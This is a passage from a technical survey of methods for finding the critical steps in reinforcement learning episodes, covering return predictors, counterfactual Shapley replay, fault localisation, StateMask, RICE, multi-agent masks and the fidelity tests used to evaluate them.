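EDGE and RUDDER need to know which actions the agent took, and a video of a robot or a person doesn't record them. Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, use only the frames and the return. Their Deep State Identifier has a return predictor and a detector, which gives every frame a score between 0 and 1. Multiplying each frame by its score produces a masked video, in which low-scoring frames fade out. Training the detector combines three aims:

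- The return predictor should still get the return right from the masked video.
- The scores should be small in total, since a detector that kept every frame would meet the first aim trivially.
- The return predictor should fail on the reverse video, in which the high-scoring frames fade out and the others remain.

Liu and colleagues tested this in a grid of rooms where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a ball. They marked the frames they considered critical, such as those just before the agent picks up the key or opens a door, and compared them with the detector's choices. The F1 score, which falls with both missed frames and false alarms, was 80 per cent with all three aims and 69 per cent with only the first. Without the third aim, training was unstable.

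The detector's scores also depended on what had happened earlier. Opening an ordinary door scored 67 out of 100 if the agent did not yet have the key and 81 if it did. Picking up the key scored 78 and opening the locked door 88, while ordinary frames scored between 50 and 57. These scores agree with people's intuitions about a task in which the important moments are obvious.

The predictor can also be trained on a label other than the return. Liu and colleagues trained it to distinguish between two agents that both reached the ball. One of them always entered a wrong room after picking up the key, and the detector gave its highest scores to the frames inside that room. Comparing returns would have shown little difference between the agents.

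### A step that only accompanies winning

All these models learn which steps are correlated with a high return. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of someone wondering whether they won a baseball game because of practice, breakfast or lucky socks. If they wear the socks to every game they have practised for, they can't tell from their results whether the socks or the practice helped.

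A five-step toy episode shows how this misleads a return predictor. An agent drives to a junction where the exit is always on the right. A lamp by the road turns green or red at random and stays lit. The lamp's color has nothing to do with the exit, but the agent has learned to turn right only when the lamp is green. When it is green, the agent also flashes its headlights before the junction and sounds its horn after it. The return is +1 if the agent reaches the exit and −1 if it misses it.

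| Step | Lamp green (win) | Lamp red (loss) | Would another action change the result? | Weights, model 1 | Weights, model 2 | Change in prediction, green lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Waits | Waits | No | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | Flashes headlights | Doesn't flash | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Turns right | Turns left | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Sounds horn | Doesn't sound horn | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
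| 5 | Drives on | Drives on | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Models 1 and 2 are linear predictors that count each action in the green column as +1 and its counterpart in the red column as −1. Model 1 relies on the turn and model 2 on the headlights, and both predict every result perfectly. So does any model that splits a total weight of 1 between steps 2, 3 and 4. A penalty on the total size of the weights would be the same for all these models, and a filter that drops steps with a low correlation to the return would keep all three steps. More episodes from the same agent wouldn't help either, because its headlight and turn actions always come from the same column.

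The last column shows the credits from a perfect predictor like the one RUDDER uses. Its prediction starts at 0 and jumps to +1 as soon as the lamp goes green, because the agent's behaviour is then settled. Step 1 therefore gets all the credit, although the agent only waited, and the turn gets none.

The formula for RUDDER's ideal credit explains why. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, the credit splits into two parts:

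Q(s_t, a_t) − Q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) = [V(s_t) − Q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})] + [Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t)]

The first bracket is luck, or how much better the new state is than the agent could have expected. The second is how much better the chosen action is than the agent's average action in that state. If an agent always takes the same action in a given state, the second bracket is always zero, and after the first step only luck receives credit. This matters a great deal when explaining a trained agent that no longer varies its actions, but much less in training, RUDDER's original purpose, because the agent is still exploring.

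A mask over video frames has a similar weakness. A frame that shows the car on the right-hand road is enough to predict the win, so a detector can keep that frame and drop the junction. Requiring the dropped frames to be useless for prediction pushes the detector to keep every informative frame, including the junction but also the headlights and the horn.

Real results show signs of the same problem. In Pong, EDGE and a recurrent network with attention both predicted 99.9 per cent of test results correctly, yet random actions at the steps EDGE ranked highest reduced the agent's wins far more than random actions at the network's top-ranked steps. Accurate prediction evidently doesn't guarantee a good ranking. In one lost game, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, in which the agent missed the ball. Guo and colleagues take this to mean that the agent lost because it was out of position. If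 so, the decisive mistake came before the highlighted steps, which mostly show the resulting loss.

More varied recordings would help. If the agent sometimes acted at random, it would occasionally flash its headlights and then turn left, and model 2 would get those episodes wrong. Recordings of several agents can also provide this variety. Without it, a return predictor's ranking is best read as a list of steps that may have mattered.

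### Replaying the episode with other actions

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes causal credit as credit that measures the effect of the action alone and filters out spurious correlations. The direct way to get it is to return to the recorded moment, change the action and see what happens. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) do this while keeping the random outcomes of the original episode where possible. They replace a set of actions with actions from a baseline policy and run the episode again. As long as the replay is in the same state and takes the same action as the recording, it reuses the recorded outcome. Where the two differ, the simulator draws a new outcome.

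The effect of the set, f(Z), is the recorded return minus the replayed return. To divide it among single steps, Li and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff:

φ_t = Σ_Z [|Z|! (T − |Z| − 1)! / T!] × [f(Z ∪ {t}) − f(Z)]

The sum runs over all sets Z that leave out step t, and T is the number of steps. φ_t is the average extra effect of replacing action t, taken over all the orders in which the actions could be replaced one by one. An action that never affects the result gets a value of zero. The number of sets doubles with each additional step in the episode, so Li and colleagues estimate the average from a random sample of sets.

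With a random baseline, the steps of the toy episode now get the right credit. If the agent turns at random under a green lamp, its expected return falls from +1 to 0, so the turn gets a credit of 1. Changing the headlights or the horn doesn't affect the expected return, so both get a credit of 0.

Li and colleagues built a similar test, in which an agent's first action leads either to a skill branch, where its last action decides the reward, or to a luck branch, where a coin toss does. They found that RUDDER and the other established methods they compared all got some part of the credit wrong. When they used the credits to train agents on a 100-step version of the test, their own method did best with noisy rewards, but several older methods did as well or better without noise.

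The choice of baseline matters as much here as it does for value gaps. In a small grid with a key and a door, a random baseline gave nearly equal credit to all 13 steps of a perfect run, because each had to be right. Li and colleagues then tried a baseline that heads straight for the goal and ignores walls. With it, the credit went to picking up the key, opening the door and some of the moves in the first room, while the steps after the door got almost none. In training, Li and colleagues use the agent's own policy as the baseline. In the toy episode, that would give every step zero credit, because under a green lamp the agent would just turn right again.

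Replaying requires a simulator that can return to a recorded state, so it lacks the main convenience of return predictors, which need only recordings. Li and colleagues have so far tested their method only on small tasks, leaving Atari games and simulated robots for later work.

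## How does replacing an agent's actions with random ones show which steps matter?

A replay shows how one recorded episode might have gone with other actions. To rank states in general, a developer can let the agent play many new episodes, replace some of its actions and see how the results change. This requires an environment where mistakes do no harm, usually a simulator, but no access to the agent's networks or value estimates. It also shows the results of actions the agent would never take, which recordings of the agent lack.

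### A method borrowed from software testing

Pouget and colleagues adapted a technique that programmers use to find bugs, called spectrum-based fault localisation. A tool runs a program on many test inputs and records which lines ran in each test and whether the test passed. Lines that run more often in failed tests than in passed ones are suspicious, and the programmer checks the most suspicious first. In the version for agents, the suspect is a replacement: in some states, a default action takes the place of the policy's own. The ranking works like this:

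1. The user sets a pass mark for an episode, such as a return above a certain number.
2. The agent starts an episode. Each time it reaches a state that is new in this episode, the algorithm tosses a biased coin. With a probability of 0.2 in the Atari games and 0.4 in CartPole, the agent takes the default action there, and it does the same if it returns to that state later in the episode.
3. The episode ends and counts as a pass or a fail.
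4. After many episodes (5,000 for CartPole), the algorithm sorts the episodes that visited a given state into four groups, according to whether the policy or the default acted there and whether the episode passed or failed.
5. A formula turns the four counts into a score for the state.

One of the formulas, called Tarantula, is

score = f / (f + p)

where f is the share of failed episodes in which the default acted in that state, and p is the same share of passed episodes. Suppose 1,000 episodes visit a state. The default acts there in 200 of them, and 150 of those fail. The policy acts there in the other 800, and 320 of those fail. Then f is 150/470, or 0.32, p is 50/530, or 0.09, and the score is 0.77. If the default made no difference, f and p would be equal and the score would be 0.5.

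A score well below 0.5 means the agent does better with the default than with its own action, so the bottom of the list would be a natural place to look for mistakes. However, states that no episode visited also get the lowest score. Pouget and colleagues also use three other formulas. When they test the rankings, they report whichever formula did best at each point, which makes the results look a little better than they are.

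McNamee and Chockler describe these formulas as correlation-based. That is a weakness in software testing, where the input determines which lines run. Here, a random draw decides whether the default action replaces the agent's, regardless of what has happened so far, so any difference in pass rates too large to be chance must come from the replacement. But that difference is averaged over episodes in which the agent also took default actions in a fifth or more of the other states, so the ranking describes an agent somewhat less capable than the real one.

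The pass mark also affects the ranking. If almost all episodes pass or almost all fail, there is little to compare, so Pouget and colleagues lowered the mark when too many episodes failed. They acknowledge that with a low mark, decisions that matter only for reaching a higher score look unimportant.

The rankings look sensible in simple tasks. In CartPole, states where the pole was close to falling scored highest, although the pole was upright most of the time. In a grid where the default was to repeat the last action, places where the agent had to turn scored higher than those where it walked straight.

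The main difficulty is that Atari screens rarely repeat exactly, and counting works only if the same state comes up many times. Pouget and colleagues shrank each screen to 18 by 14 pixels with a few shades of grey and treated identical results as one state. Even so, in 6 of 23 Atari games, the agent could not reach 90 per cent of its original score by following its policy in the ranked states and taking the default action elsewhere. In Boxing, 75 per cent of the states the agent met in this test had never come up during the ranking. A better description of the state helps, but someone has to design it for each game. In Breakout, describing the screen only by the positions of the ball and paddle cut the share of steps at which the agent needed its policy from 54 to 41 per cent.

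### A second network that decides when to interfere

StateMask uses a neural network instead of a table of counts, so it can score states that never came up in training. Cheng and colleagues call it a mask network. At every step it takes in the same state as the target agent and outputs 0 or 1:

- 0: the agent takes the action its policy chose.
- 1: the agent takes a random action, and the step counts as masked.

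The target agent stays fixed, so it is part of the mask network's environment, and training the mask network is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with two actions. A state's importance is the probability that the trained mask network outputs 0 in that state.

Training one mask network on whole episodes accounts for the combined effects of random actions. In Pong, for example, a run of random moves can leave the paddle too far away to reach the ball. The network's success depends on the return after all its masking, so it can learn to mask some of these steps and stop before the paddle has strayed too far.

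The mask's aim is to leave the return as it was:

minimise |η(masked agent) − η(original agent)|

where η is the expected return. Cheng and colleagues estimate the original agent's return in advance by averaging 500 episodes. On its own, this objective has a useless solution, which is never to mask anything. They therefore add the requirement that the network's average output be at least c, a number between 0 and 1, which forces it to find steps where randomness does little damage.

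Training ranged from 800 steps for CartPole to 80 million for the strategy game StarCraft II. Once trained, the network can score all the steps of a new episode in about the time it takes to look up the agent's state values.

### Why the absolute value causes trouble

Minimising the gap is difficult with standard training algorithms because they can raise or lower the masked agent's return but aren't designed to stop when it matches the original agent's. If each round of training simply raises the masked return when it is lower than the original and lowers it when it is higher, it can keep overshooting. For example, suppose the original return is 0.40, the masked return is 0.38 and each update moves the masked return by 0.05. It will keep alternating between 0.43 and 0.38.

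Cheng and colleagues avoid this by limiting how far the return may move in one round. They show that the gap cannot grow as long as

η(old mask) ≤ η(new mask) ≤ 2η(original) − η(old mask)

The upper limit is as far above the original return as the current masked return is below it. If the original return is 0.40 and the current masked return is 0.30, the next masked return can be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.50 without the gap exceeding 0.10.

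The return of a new mask isn't known until somebody runs it. Cheng and colleagues therefore use an estimate, L, which predicts the new mask's return from episodes played with the old one. The estimate comes from an established training method, trust region policy optimisation. Its error has an upper bound that grows with the KL divergence between the two masks, a measure of how differently they distribute their probabilities. This gives the surrogate problem that replaces the absolute value:

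maximise L(new mask), subject to

- L(new mask) ≤ 2η(original) − η(old mask) − δ
- average output of the new mask ≥ c
- average KL divergence between the old and new masks ≤ δ

Maximising L pushes the masked return up towards the original. The first condition stops it from overshooting, the second ensures that some steps are masked, and the third keeps the estimate reliable. The small number δ is a safety margin.

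In the actual program, a multiplier λ enforces the first condition. It starts at 0 and grows while the estimated return is above the limit. Once λ exceeds 1, the objective changes sign and training lowers the masked return. Training still switches between raising and lowering the masked return, but λ grows gradually and each update is small, so the return should swing less.

The proof that the gap never grows applies under exact conditions that the program only approximates. The proof requires a limit on the largest KL divergence, but the program limits the average, and does so indirectly through PPO's clipped updates. Even so, Cheng and colleagues report that the gap shrank steadily in all ten of their games until it levelled off.

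The program enforces the minimum share of masked steps even more loosely, by adding a bonus to the objective equal to the average output multiplied by a weight w. For five of the ten games, including CartPole and StarCraft II, Cheng and colleagues set w to 0, so the objective did not reward masking. The networks probably still masked many steps, because an untrained network masks more or less at random and training does little to undo masks that don't worsen the objective. In the two games where they varied w between 0 and 0.01, a positive weight could increase the share of masked steps but made little difference to how well the rankings did in tests.

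### How close the returns were

To check the result, Cheng and colleagues ran 500 episodes with and without the mask in each game and repeated this three times. They measured the relative error, which is the difference between the two returns divided by the size of the return without the mask. It averaged 5.17 per cent over the ten games, with a maximum of 14.98 per cent.

| Game | Agent's return | Relative error (%) |
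|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 99.34 | 0.00 |
| StarCraft II | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Pong | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| Connect 4 | 0.91 | 2.09 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass (one robot runs past another) | −0.13 | 2.58 |
| Pendulum | −144.16 | 5.56 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.76 | 6.43 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 0.13 | 7.78 |
| Breakthrough (a board game) | 0.98 | 11.02 |
| DouDizhu (a card game) | 0.40 | 14.98 |

Many of the returns are small because they are discounted, and most of the gaps are also small in absolute terms. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, the gap was about 0.003, less than the 0.01 by which the return varied between repeats. The largest percentage gap, in DouDizhu, was about 0.06 in absolute terms.

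These figures show that the training worked as intended, but they are weak evidence that the rankings are right, because a mask that never interfered would have an error of zero. CartPole's perfect score, with w set to 0, means little unless we know how many steps the network masked.

Cheng and colleagues' examples are more informative, although they are a small selection. In a StarCraft II game that the agent won, the mask network marked the early steps as important, when the agent was choosing what to build. It marked the final attack as unimportant, because the opponent's army was already gone and the agent's units attack without orders. In a lost game of Connect 4, it picked out the agent's second-to-last move, when another column would have kept a chance of winning. By the last move, every column led to a loss. The lost Pong rally should ideally show the same pattern, because its last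 frames didn't matter either.

### When two important steps cancel out

StateMask's objective depends only on the total change in return, so an important good move can hide an important bad one. Suppose every episode contains two states, X and Y. In X the agent makes an excellent move, and a random action would lose 10 points of return on average. In Y it makes a blunder, and a random action would gain 10 points on average. If the two effects add up, randomizing both actions leaves the average return unchanged.

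| Masked states | Total loss | StateMask's gap |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| X only | +10 | 10 |
| Y only | −10 | 10 |
| X and Y | 0 | 0 |

Masking both states gives a gap of zero, just like masking neither, and also counts toward the minimum share of masked steps. Training therefore favors masking both, which puts the two most important states in the episode at the bottom of the ranking.

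The loss from a random action in X and the gain from one in Y don't have to be equal. If a random action in Y gained only 4 points, the network could mask Y every time and X 40 per cent of the time, and the average return would again stay the same. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the problem for good and bad steps in the same episode. It can also occur across episodes, because η in their formula is an average over all of them. If X came up only in some games and Y only in others, the points lost in the first group could still cancel out those gained in the second.

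Pouget's method avoids this because it scores each state separately. X would score above 0.5 and Y below it, provided the changes in return were large enough to move episodes across the pass mark.

StateMask does rank a blunder as important when nothing offsets it. Masking Y alone would open a gap by raising the return, so the network leaves Y unmasked. This is an advantage over simply training the mask to maximise the return, which Cheng and colleagues tried on four weaker agents, three of them taken from halfway through training. The simpler mask had a larger relative error in all four games, for instance 28.57 per cent against StateMask's 12.89 per cent in Breakthrough. It had learned to replace the agents' mistakes with random actions, so the masked agents played better than the originals and the mistakes ranked as unimportant.

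### A bonus for every random action

A year later, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, took up the simpler idea after all, as part of a system that retrains agents from their critical states. They justify it with an assumption: in every state, a random action is on average no better than the policy's own choice. In symbols,

(1/|A|) Σ_a Q(s, a) ≤ V(s) for every state s

Under the assumption, masking can never raise the expected return. The masked return minus the original return is a weighted sum over the states the masked agent visits. Each state contributes the probability of masking it times the average advantage of a random action there, which is never positive under the assumption. Minimizing the gap between the two returns is therefore the same as maximizing the masked return. Training no longer needs the absolute value, the surrogate problem or the multiplier, so unmodified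 PPO can train the mask.

Maximising the return would again lead the network never to mask anything. RICE therefore pays it a bonus α for every masked step, so that its reward at step t is

r_t + α m_t

where m_t is 1 if the step is masked and 0 otherwise.

The effect of α is easiest to see for a single decision. Suppose the mask network has one choice to make, in state s, and the agent follows its own policy from then on. If the network leaves the agent alone, the expected return is V(s). If it masks the step, it can expect the average action value plus the bonus:

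(1/|A|) Σ_a Q(s, a) + α

Masking pays when the second amount is larger than the first, which is when

V(s) − (1/|A|) Σ_a Q(s, a) < α

The left-hand side is the expected loss from a random action, so the network should mask a step exactly when that loss is below α. If the agent always takes the action with the highest value, V(s) equals max_a Q(s, a), and the left-hand side becomes the best-minus-average gap that Huang and colleagues used. The bonus α then serves as their threshold t. In the three invented Pong positions compared earlier, the gaps were 1.07, 0.73 and 0.53, so with an α of 0.6 the network would mask only the third.

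Over a whole episode the comparison is the same, except that the values include the effects of later masking and later bonuses. RICE's mask is therefore closely related to the lazy-MDP, where the agent receives a penalty for each action it chooses itself. Penalizing control is equivalent to rewarding its absence if all episodes are equally long. If they aren't, RICE's bonus also gives the network a slight incentive to prolong the episode. Unlike a lazy-MDP, RICE leaves the target agent's policy unchanged.

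The derivation also shows that the method only separates states with a loss above α from those with a loss below it, and gives no order within either group. An ideal network would mask with a probability of 0 or 1 except in states where the loss equals α. In RICE's theoretical argument, Cheng and colleagues treat the network's output as proportional to the gap between the chosen action's value and the average, but the objective doesn't guarantee this. Real networks output intermediate probabilities, which may well be related to the size of the loss, since large losses are easier to learn about. But this ordering is a by-product of training, and more training could remove it.

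The assumption has to hold in every state, and it fails wherever the agent makes a bad enough mistake. Cheng and colleagues call it reasonable because a trained policy should perform much better than a random one, which is true over whole episodes but not necessarily in each state. For the wrong move in the lost Pong rally, the expected loss from a random action is −0.67. This is below any positive α, so the network would mask the step and rank the decisive mistake as unimportant.

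How much this matters in practice depends on the agent. Cheng and colleagues tested the rankings in eight tasks, including simulated robots, driving and defending a computer network. RICE's mask did about as well as StateMask and took 16.8 per cent less time to train on average. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, training time fell from about 4.3 hours to 3.5. The similar performance seems to conflict with the earlier result that a mask trained to maximise the return did worse. One possible explanation is that some of these agents made few serious mistakes. In three of the four robot tasks, retraining later raised the score by less than 6 per cent, so the assumption may have held in most of the states those agents visited.

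Values of α from 0.0001 to 0.01 also gave similar results, but even the largest was tiny compared with the returns in some tasks. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated robot runs for 1,000 steps, the agent scored about 2,000, and masking every step would have earned at most 10 points in bonuses. In a game where the whole return is 1 for a win, bonuses at the same α could outweigh the return. Users have to choose α to suit the scale of the rewards, as they do with any threshold on a value gap. An attacker could also train a mask to do harm and use it to look for steps to attack.

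### Masks for several agents

In a game with several players, StateMask explains one agent at a time and treats the others as part of the environment. This can mislead when teammates cover for each other. For example, if either of two defenders can stop a shot, one can move at random and the other will still save the goal. A separate mask for each defender would therefore rate both as unimportant, even though the team concedes if both move at random.

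In *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduce EMAI, which jointly trains one masking agent for each member of a team whose policies stay fixed. At every step, each masking agent decides whether its team member acts at random. Training minimizes the absolute gap in return, as in StateMask, and adds a bonus β for every masked member. EMAI then ranks the team members at each step, as well as the steps themselves.

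With ten team members, there are 1,024 ways to choose whom to mask at a single step, too many to try. EMAI therefore estimates a value for each masking agent's choice from what its team member observes, and a central network combines these values into one for the team. The central network's weights can't be negative, so the best choice for each masking agent separately is also best for the estimated total. In seven team tasks, EMAI scored between 11 and 118 per cent higher than three other methods on a test of its rankings. Because the objective still compares total returns, one member's good action could presumably cancel another's bad one, just as two steps can in StateMask.

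Maliha and Hougen (2025), in *MAGIC-MASK*, train the agents and their masks at the same time. Each agent's mask outputs a number m between 0 and 1. The agent follows its policy if m is above 0.5 and acts at random otherwise, so a high output means that the state is important, the reverse of StateMask's convention. The agents also share lists of states so that each can concentrate on states the others haven't tested. The main text describes the shared states as those where the masks made the agents act at random, but an appendix describes them as those with a high m. In Pong, each agent plays in its own copy of the game, and sharing these lists is the only contact between them.

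It is hard to tell from the paper how the masks find critical states. The part of the training loss that Maliha and Hougen write out is

(average of m − 0.5)²

which doesn't involve the reward. A mask that output exactly 0.5 in every state would make this zero while randomising every action. Identifying critical states must therefore depend on two further terms, one for preserving the reward and one for the quality of the explanation, which they name but do not define.

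Maliha and Hougen report that random actions at the steps their method marked as critical cut the return by 15 to 16 per cent in four games, compared with about 12 per cent for StateMask. In a football game with three attackers, the return fell by 3.25 with their method and by 2.00 with Chen and colleagues' method. Maliha and Hougen say that a larger drop indicates a better explanation, but elsewhere in the paper they credit their method with the smallest drop.

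A more basic problem with the comparison is that they trained separate agents for each method, so a larger drop may reflect a different agent instead of a better ranking. Some figures are also puzzling, such as their Pong agent's average of 22.5 points, since a standard game ends when one side reaches 21. The clearest benefit they report is faster training, with their Pong agents reaching a target score after about 1.3 million steps, compared with 1.5 million for a version modelled on StateMask. EMAI is the closer fit for someone who wants to know which decisions matter in a team that is already trained, because it doesn't change the team's policies.

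## How is a ranking of steps tested, and what do the tests miss?

Most tasks have no list of the truly critical steps to check a ranking against, so researchers make the agent act at random at the steps a method ranked highest and measure how much the return changes. Guo and colleagues introduced the standard version of this test with EDGE in 2021. In their 2025 survey, Cheng and colleagues still describe disturbing the marked steps as the common way to check an explanation.

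### Replay, disturb, hand back

The tester can't just edit the recorded actions, because one changed action alters everything that follows and the rest of the recording no longer applies. The fidelity test therefore goes back into the game:

1. The explanation method ranks the steps of a recorded episode, and the tester takes the top K.
2. Among these, the tester finds the longest unbroken run of steps. If the top eight are steps 40, 41, 42, 43, 90, 91, 120 and 170, the window is steps 40 to 43 and its length, l, is 4.
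3. The simulator replays the recorded actions up to the start of the window.
4. The agent takes random actions for l steps. A policy with a memory still receives the observations, so its memory has no gap.
5. The agent's own policy plays the rest of the episode.
6. The tester subtracts the recorded return from the new one to get the change, d.

EDGE's fidelity score is

log(l/T) − log(|d|/d_max)

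where T is the length of the episode and d_max is the largest change in return that the game allows. A low score is good, because it means that a short window had a large effect. In StateMask, Cheng and colleagues reversed the sign so that a high score is good, and later work has kept their version:

log(d/d_max) − log(l/L)

Here L is the length of the episode and d is again the size of the change. If the window covers 10 per cent of the episode and the return changes by 80 per cent of the maximum, EDGE's formula gives log(0.1) − log(0.8) = −2.08, using natural logarithms, and the later formula gives +2.08.

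The choice of window has changed too. In RICE, Cheng and colleagues slide a fixed-width window along the episode and use the position with the highest average importance. Scores from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, even after correcting the sign.

### Which methods scored best

Guo and colleagues tested EDGE on Pong and two games between simulated robots. They compared it with methods that learn to predict the return from recordings: a recurrent network with attention, a "rationale" network that selects which steps its predictor may use, RUDDER, and several saliency methods, which measure how sensitive a prediction is to each step. EDGE had the best score in all three games at every K. The attention and rationale networks, which are supposed to be interpretable by design, did not consistently beat RUDDER or the saliency methods.

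Cheng and colleagues ran a larger test of StateMask, using ten games and 500 episodes per game. They set K to 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent of the steps and repeated everything three times. StateMask scored highest in every game. They attributed its large lead over EDGE in the card game DouDizhu and in StarCraft II to EDGE's difficulty with long episodes.

The two value-based methods in that comparison were weaker than their descriptions suggest. "Value-max" ranks states by the state value, V(s). Cheng and colleagues attribute it to Amir and Amir and to Huang and colleagues, but both teams used the gap between action values. V(s) is high wherever the agent is doing well, including in a won position where its actions no longer matter. The other method used the lazy-gap formula, but apparently with the target agent's own action values, which had to be approximated in some games. StateMask's better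 result therefore shows little about HIGHLIGHTS, and only somewhat more about value gaps in general.

In the eight tasks where RICE's simpler mask matched StateMask's, both also beat a random ranking every time.

### What counts as a high score?

A fidelity score means little without a random ranking to compare it with. If an agent wins a game half the time whatever it does, a replayed episode will end differently from the recording half the time, so the average change is 50 per cent of the maximum. A window covering 10 per cent of the episode then scores +1.61, although no step affects the result.

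Yu and colleagues built the comparison into their measure for AIRS. They divide the change in return from the chosen steps by the change from randomly chosen ones:

|R_select − R_origin| / |R_random − R_origin|

In the game of luck this ratio is 1, as it should be. If the windows are equally long, the logarithm of the ratio is the difference between the two fidelity scores. AIRS had the highest ratio in all the applications tested, which included simulated driving and moving through a computer network. The tests randomised a single step in tasks with short episodes and 5 per cent of the episode in tasks with long ones.

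The advantage disappeared when Yu and colleagues randomised more steps. At six steps in a blockchain mining task, or 30 per cent of the episode in driving, the ratio fell below 1 for every method, including AIRS. They suggest that in these tasks a long run of random actions ends the episode early wherever it occurs. They conclude that explanations should focus on single steps or short sequences.

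That would explain a ratio close to 1, but a ratio below 1 means that random windows did more damage than the chosen ones. The timing of the windows may be the reason. A car that crashes early loses the reward for the rest of the drive, so a method that favours later steps picks windows where a crash loses less reward. If timing does have this effect, part of any fidelity score reflects when the window falls, and a fairer baseline would use random windows from the same part of the episode as the chosen ones.

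The formula also tends to give short windows higher scores. In an episode of 200 steps, a single random action that changes the return by 5 per cent of the maximum scores +2.30, while a 20-step window that changes it by 80 per cent scores only +2.08. Because step 2 of the test takes the longest unbroken run, a method whose top steps are scattered gets a short window and therefore an advantage in the score. Cheng and colleagues' survey describes a simpler measure that avoids this problem, the change in performance after disturbing a fixed number of steps.

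### Separating the action from luck

Comparing with random windows leaves the same luck on both sides of the ratio, which pulls the ratio towards 1. Replaying the original action is a more direct check, and *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses it as a placebo. After an agent that uses software tools fails a run, *ReplayRCA* returns the simulator to one step, substitutes a different action and lets the agent continue five times. It then does the same with the original action. The difference between the two success rates is the effect of the action. In the game of luck, this difference would be zero on average.

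All these tests assume that the simulator returns to the recorded moment. If the game involves chance, replaying the same actions may lead somewhere else unless the simulator also reproduces the same random numbers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that researchers should measure and report how faithful their replays are. They list several methods that rerun agents from saved points and find that none does so. ReplayRCA comes close because it re-executes every recorded action and confirms that each observation matches byte for byte before changing anything.

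### A test that resembles the training

A high fidelity score means that the return is sensitive to random actions in the window. StateMask's network learns exactly this sensitivity during training, whereas EDGE only learns to predict returns from recordings in which the agent follows its own policy, so the comparison somewhat favors StateMask. It is a fair test of whether StateMask's network learned its task and can apply it to new episodes, but weaker evidence that StateMask would also outperform EDGE under another definition of importance, such as the harm from the worst action or from a default like staying still.

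Random actions also take the agent to states it would never reach by itself. In a 200-step game of Pong, 40 consecutive steps of random movement can leave the paddle in a corner from which the agent has never had to recover. The resulting loss counts as evidence that those steps were critical, but it may mostly show that the agent is bad at recovering.

A test can replace a step with one the agent might plausibly have chosen. In *CausalFlow* (2026), a language model proposes small corrections to a step, such as a different argument for the same tool, and the run continues from there. This keeps the agent in situations it is used to, but a decisive mistake can look harmless if the language model doesn't propose the right correction. When the changed run can't be executed, CausalFlow predicts the outcome instead of observing it, which loses the main advantage of replaying.

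### Two critical moments, one window

Because the test disturbs only a single window, it can miss important steps that are far apart. If an agent must pick up a key at step 30 and open a door at step 120, a good ranking puts both moments at the top, but the test disturbs only the longer run of top-ranked steps. A ranking that put only the key moment at the top could get the same score.

The practical reason for this is that once the agent has acted at random around step 30, step 120 of the new episode is no longer the step that the method ranked. The tester could use the method to rank the new episode as it unfolds, but this works only with methods that don't need the whole recording, such as a mask network. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that using several windows could improve their test, and list this as future work.

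Cheng and colleagues' survey also describes the reverse test, in which the tester disturbs the steps ranked as unimportant and expects the return to stay about the same. This test covers many scattered steps at once. StateMask's comparison of returns with and without the mask is a test of this kind, although good and bad effects can cancel out.

### Important, but was it right?

Because the score uses the size of the change, turning a win into a loss counts the same as turning a loss into a win. Yu and colleagues chose this because they wanted to find the steps with the greatest influence in either direction. It also helps in finding faults. Cheng and colleagues found that, on their four weaker agents, StateMask also had better fidelity scores than the mask that maximised the return and so overlooked mistakes.

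However, a high score doesn't distinguish a mistake from a good move. In one episode that Yu and colleagues examined, an agent was supposed to take over a simulated computer network but kept attacking machines it already controlled. AIRS marked one step in the middle as critical. When the agent took a single random action at that step instead, it went on to take over the whole network.

They also replaced the agent's action with a random alternative in the five states that AIRS selected most often in the blockchain task. This raised the average reward in two states, by 0.187 and 0.271, and lowered it in the other three, by 0.064 to 0.443. A developer who changed the agent's behaviour in all five because they were "critical" would therefore have made it worse in three. Keeping the sign of d would have separated the two groups without extra computation.

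Even the sign shows only how the agent's action compares with a random one. An action can be better than random and still be a mistake if a better one was available.

A ranking can also be tested against human judgement. For *SeekJudge* (2026), annotators labelled every step of an agent's attempts at 278 computer tasks as correct or incorrect. About 500 of the roughly 5,000 steps were errors. These labels show whether a step was wrong, which the fidelity test does not, but they don't show whether the step affected the outcome. A wrong click has no consequences if the agent immediately undoes it, and the outcome can depend on a correct click. Finding the mistakes that made the agent fail therefore requires both kinds of information.

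### Does the ranking stay the same?

A ranking that changes whenever the method is retrained is of little use to a developer. Yu and colleagues ran each method ten times with different random seeds and measured how much its importance scores changed. Linear regression, which gives every episode the same ranking, was the most stable, followed by AIRS and attention. Two saliency methods that use random numbers were the least stable. Value gaps don't vary with the seed, because they are computed directly from the agent's networks. Stability is only a minimum requirement, since a method that always picked the last step would be perfectly stable.

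Correctness is easier to check in an artificial task where the right answer is known. For *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) wrote small mathematical models and chose the effect of each step in advance. In one model, two steps jointly influenced the result and a third had no influence. Shah's method, which uses Shapley values, gave the first two steps 0.44 and 0.45 and the third almost nothing. The total was 0.909, against an exact answer of 0.91. This is strong evidence that the calculation is right, but the models lack the long episodes and unfamiliar states that cause trouble in real tasks.

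In a real task, one can at least check whether repeating the replays gives the same answer. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) did this with a language model agent performing simulated household chores. Zhang took four steps from each of 43 runs and tried the original action and four alternatives at each step. The agent finished the run 16 times after each action. Zhang then repeated the whole procedure with fresh randomness, for a total of 27,520 continuations.

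The two rounds agreed fairly well on the size of the effects, with a Pearson correlation of 0.736, but much less on their order, with a rank correlation of 0.330. Both correlations were 0.236 with a single continuation per action in the first round, so more replays mainly improved agreement on size. Agreement was better within a run, where 103 of 150 untied pairs of steps had the same order in both rounds.

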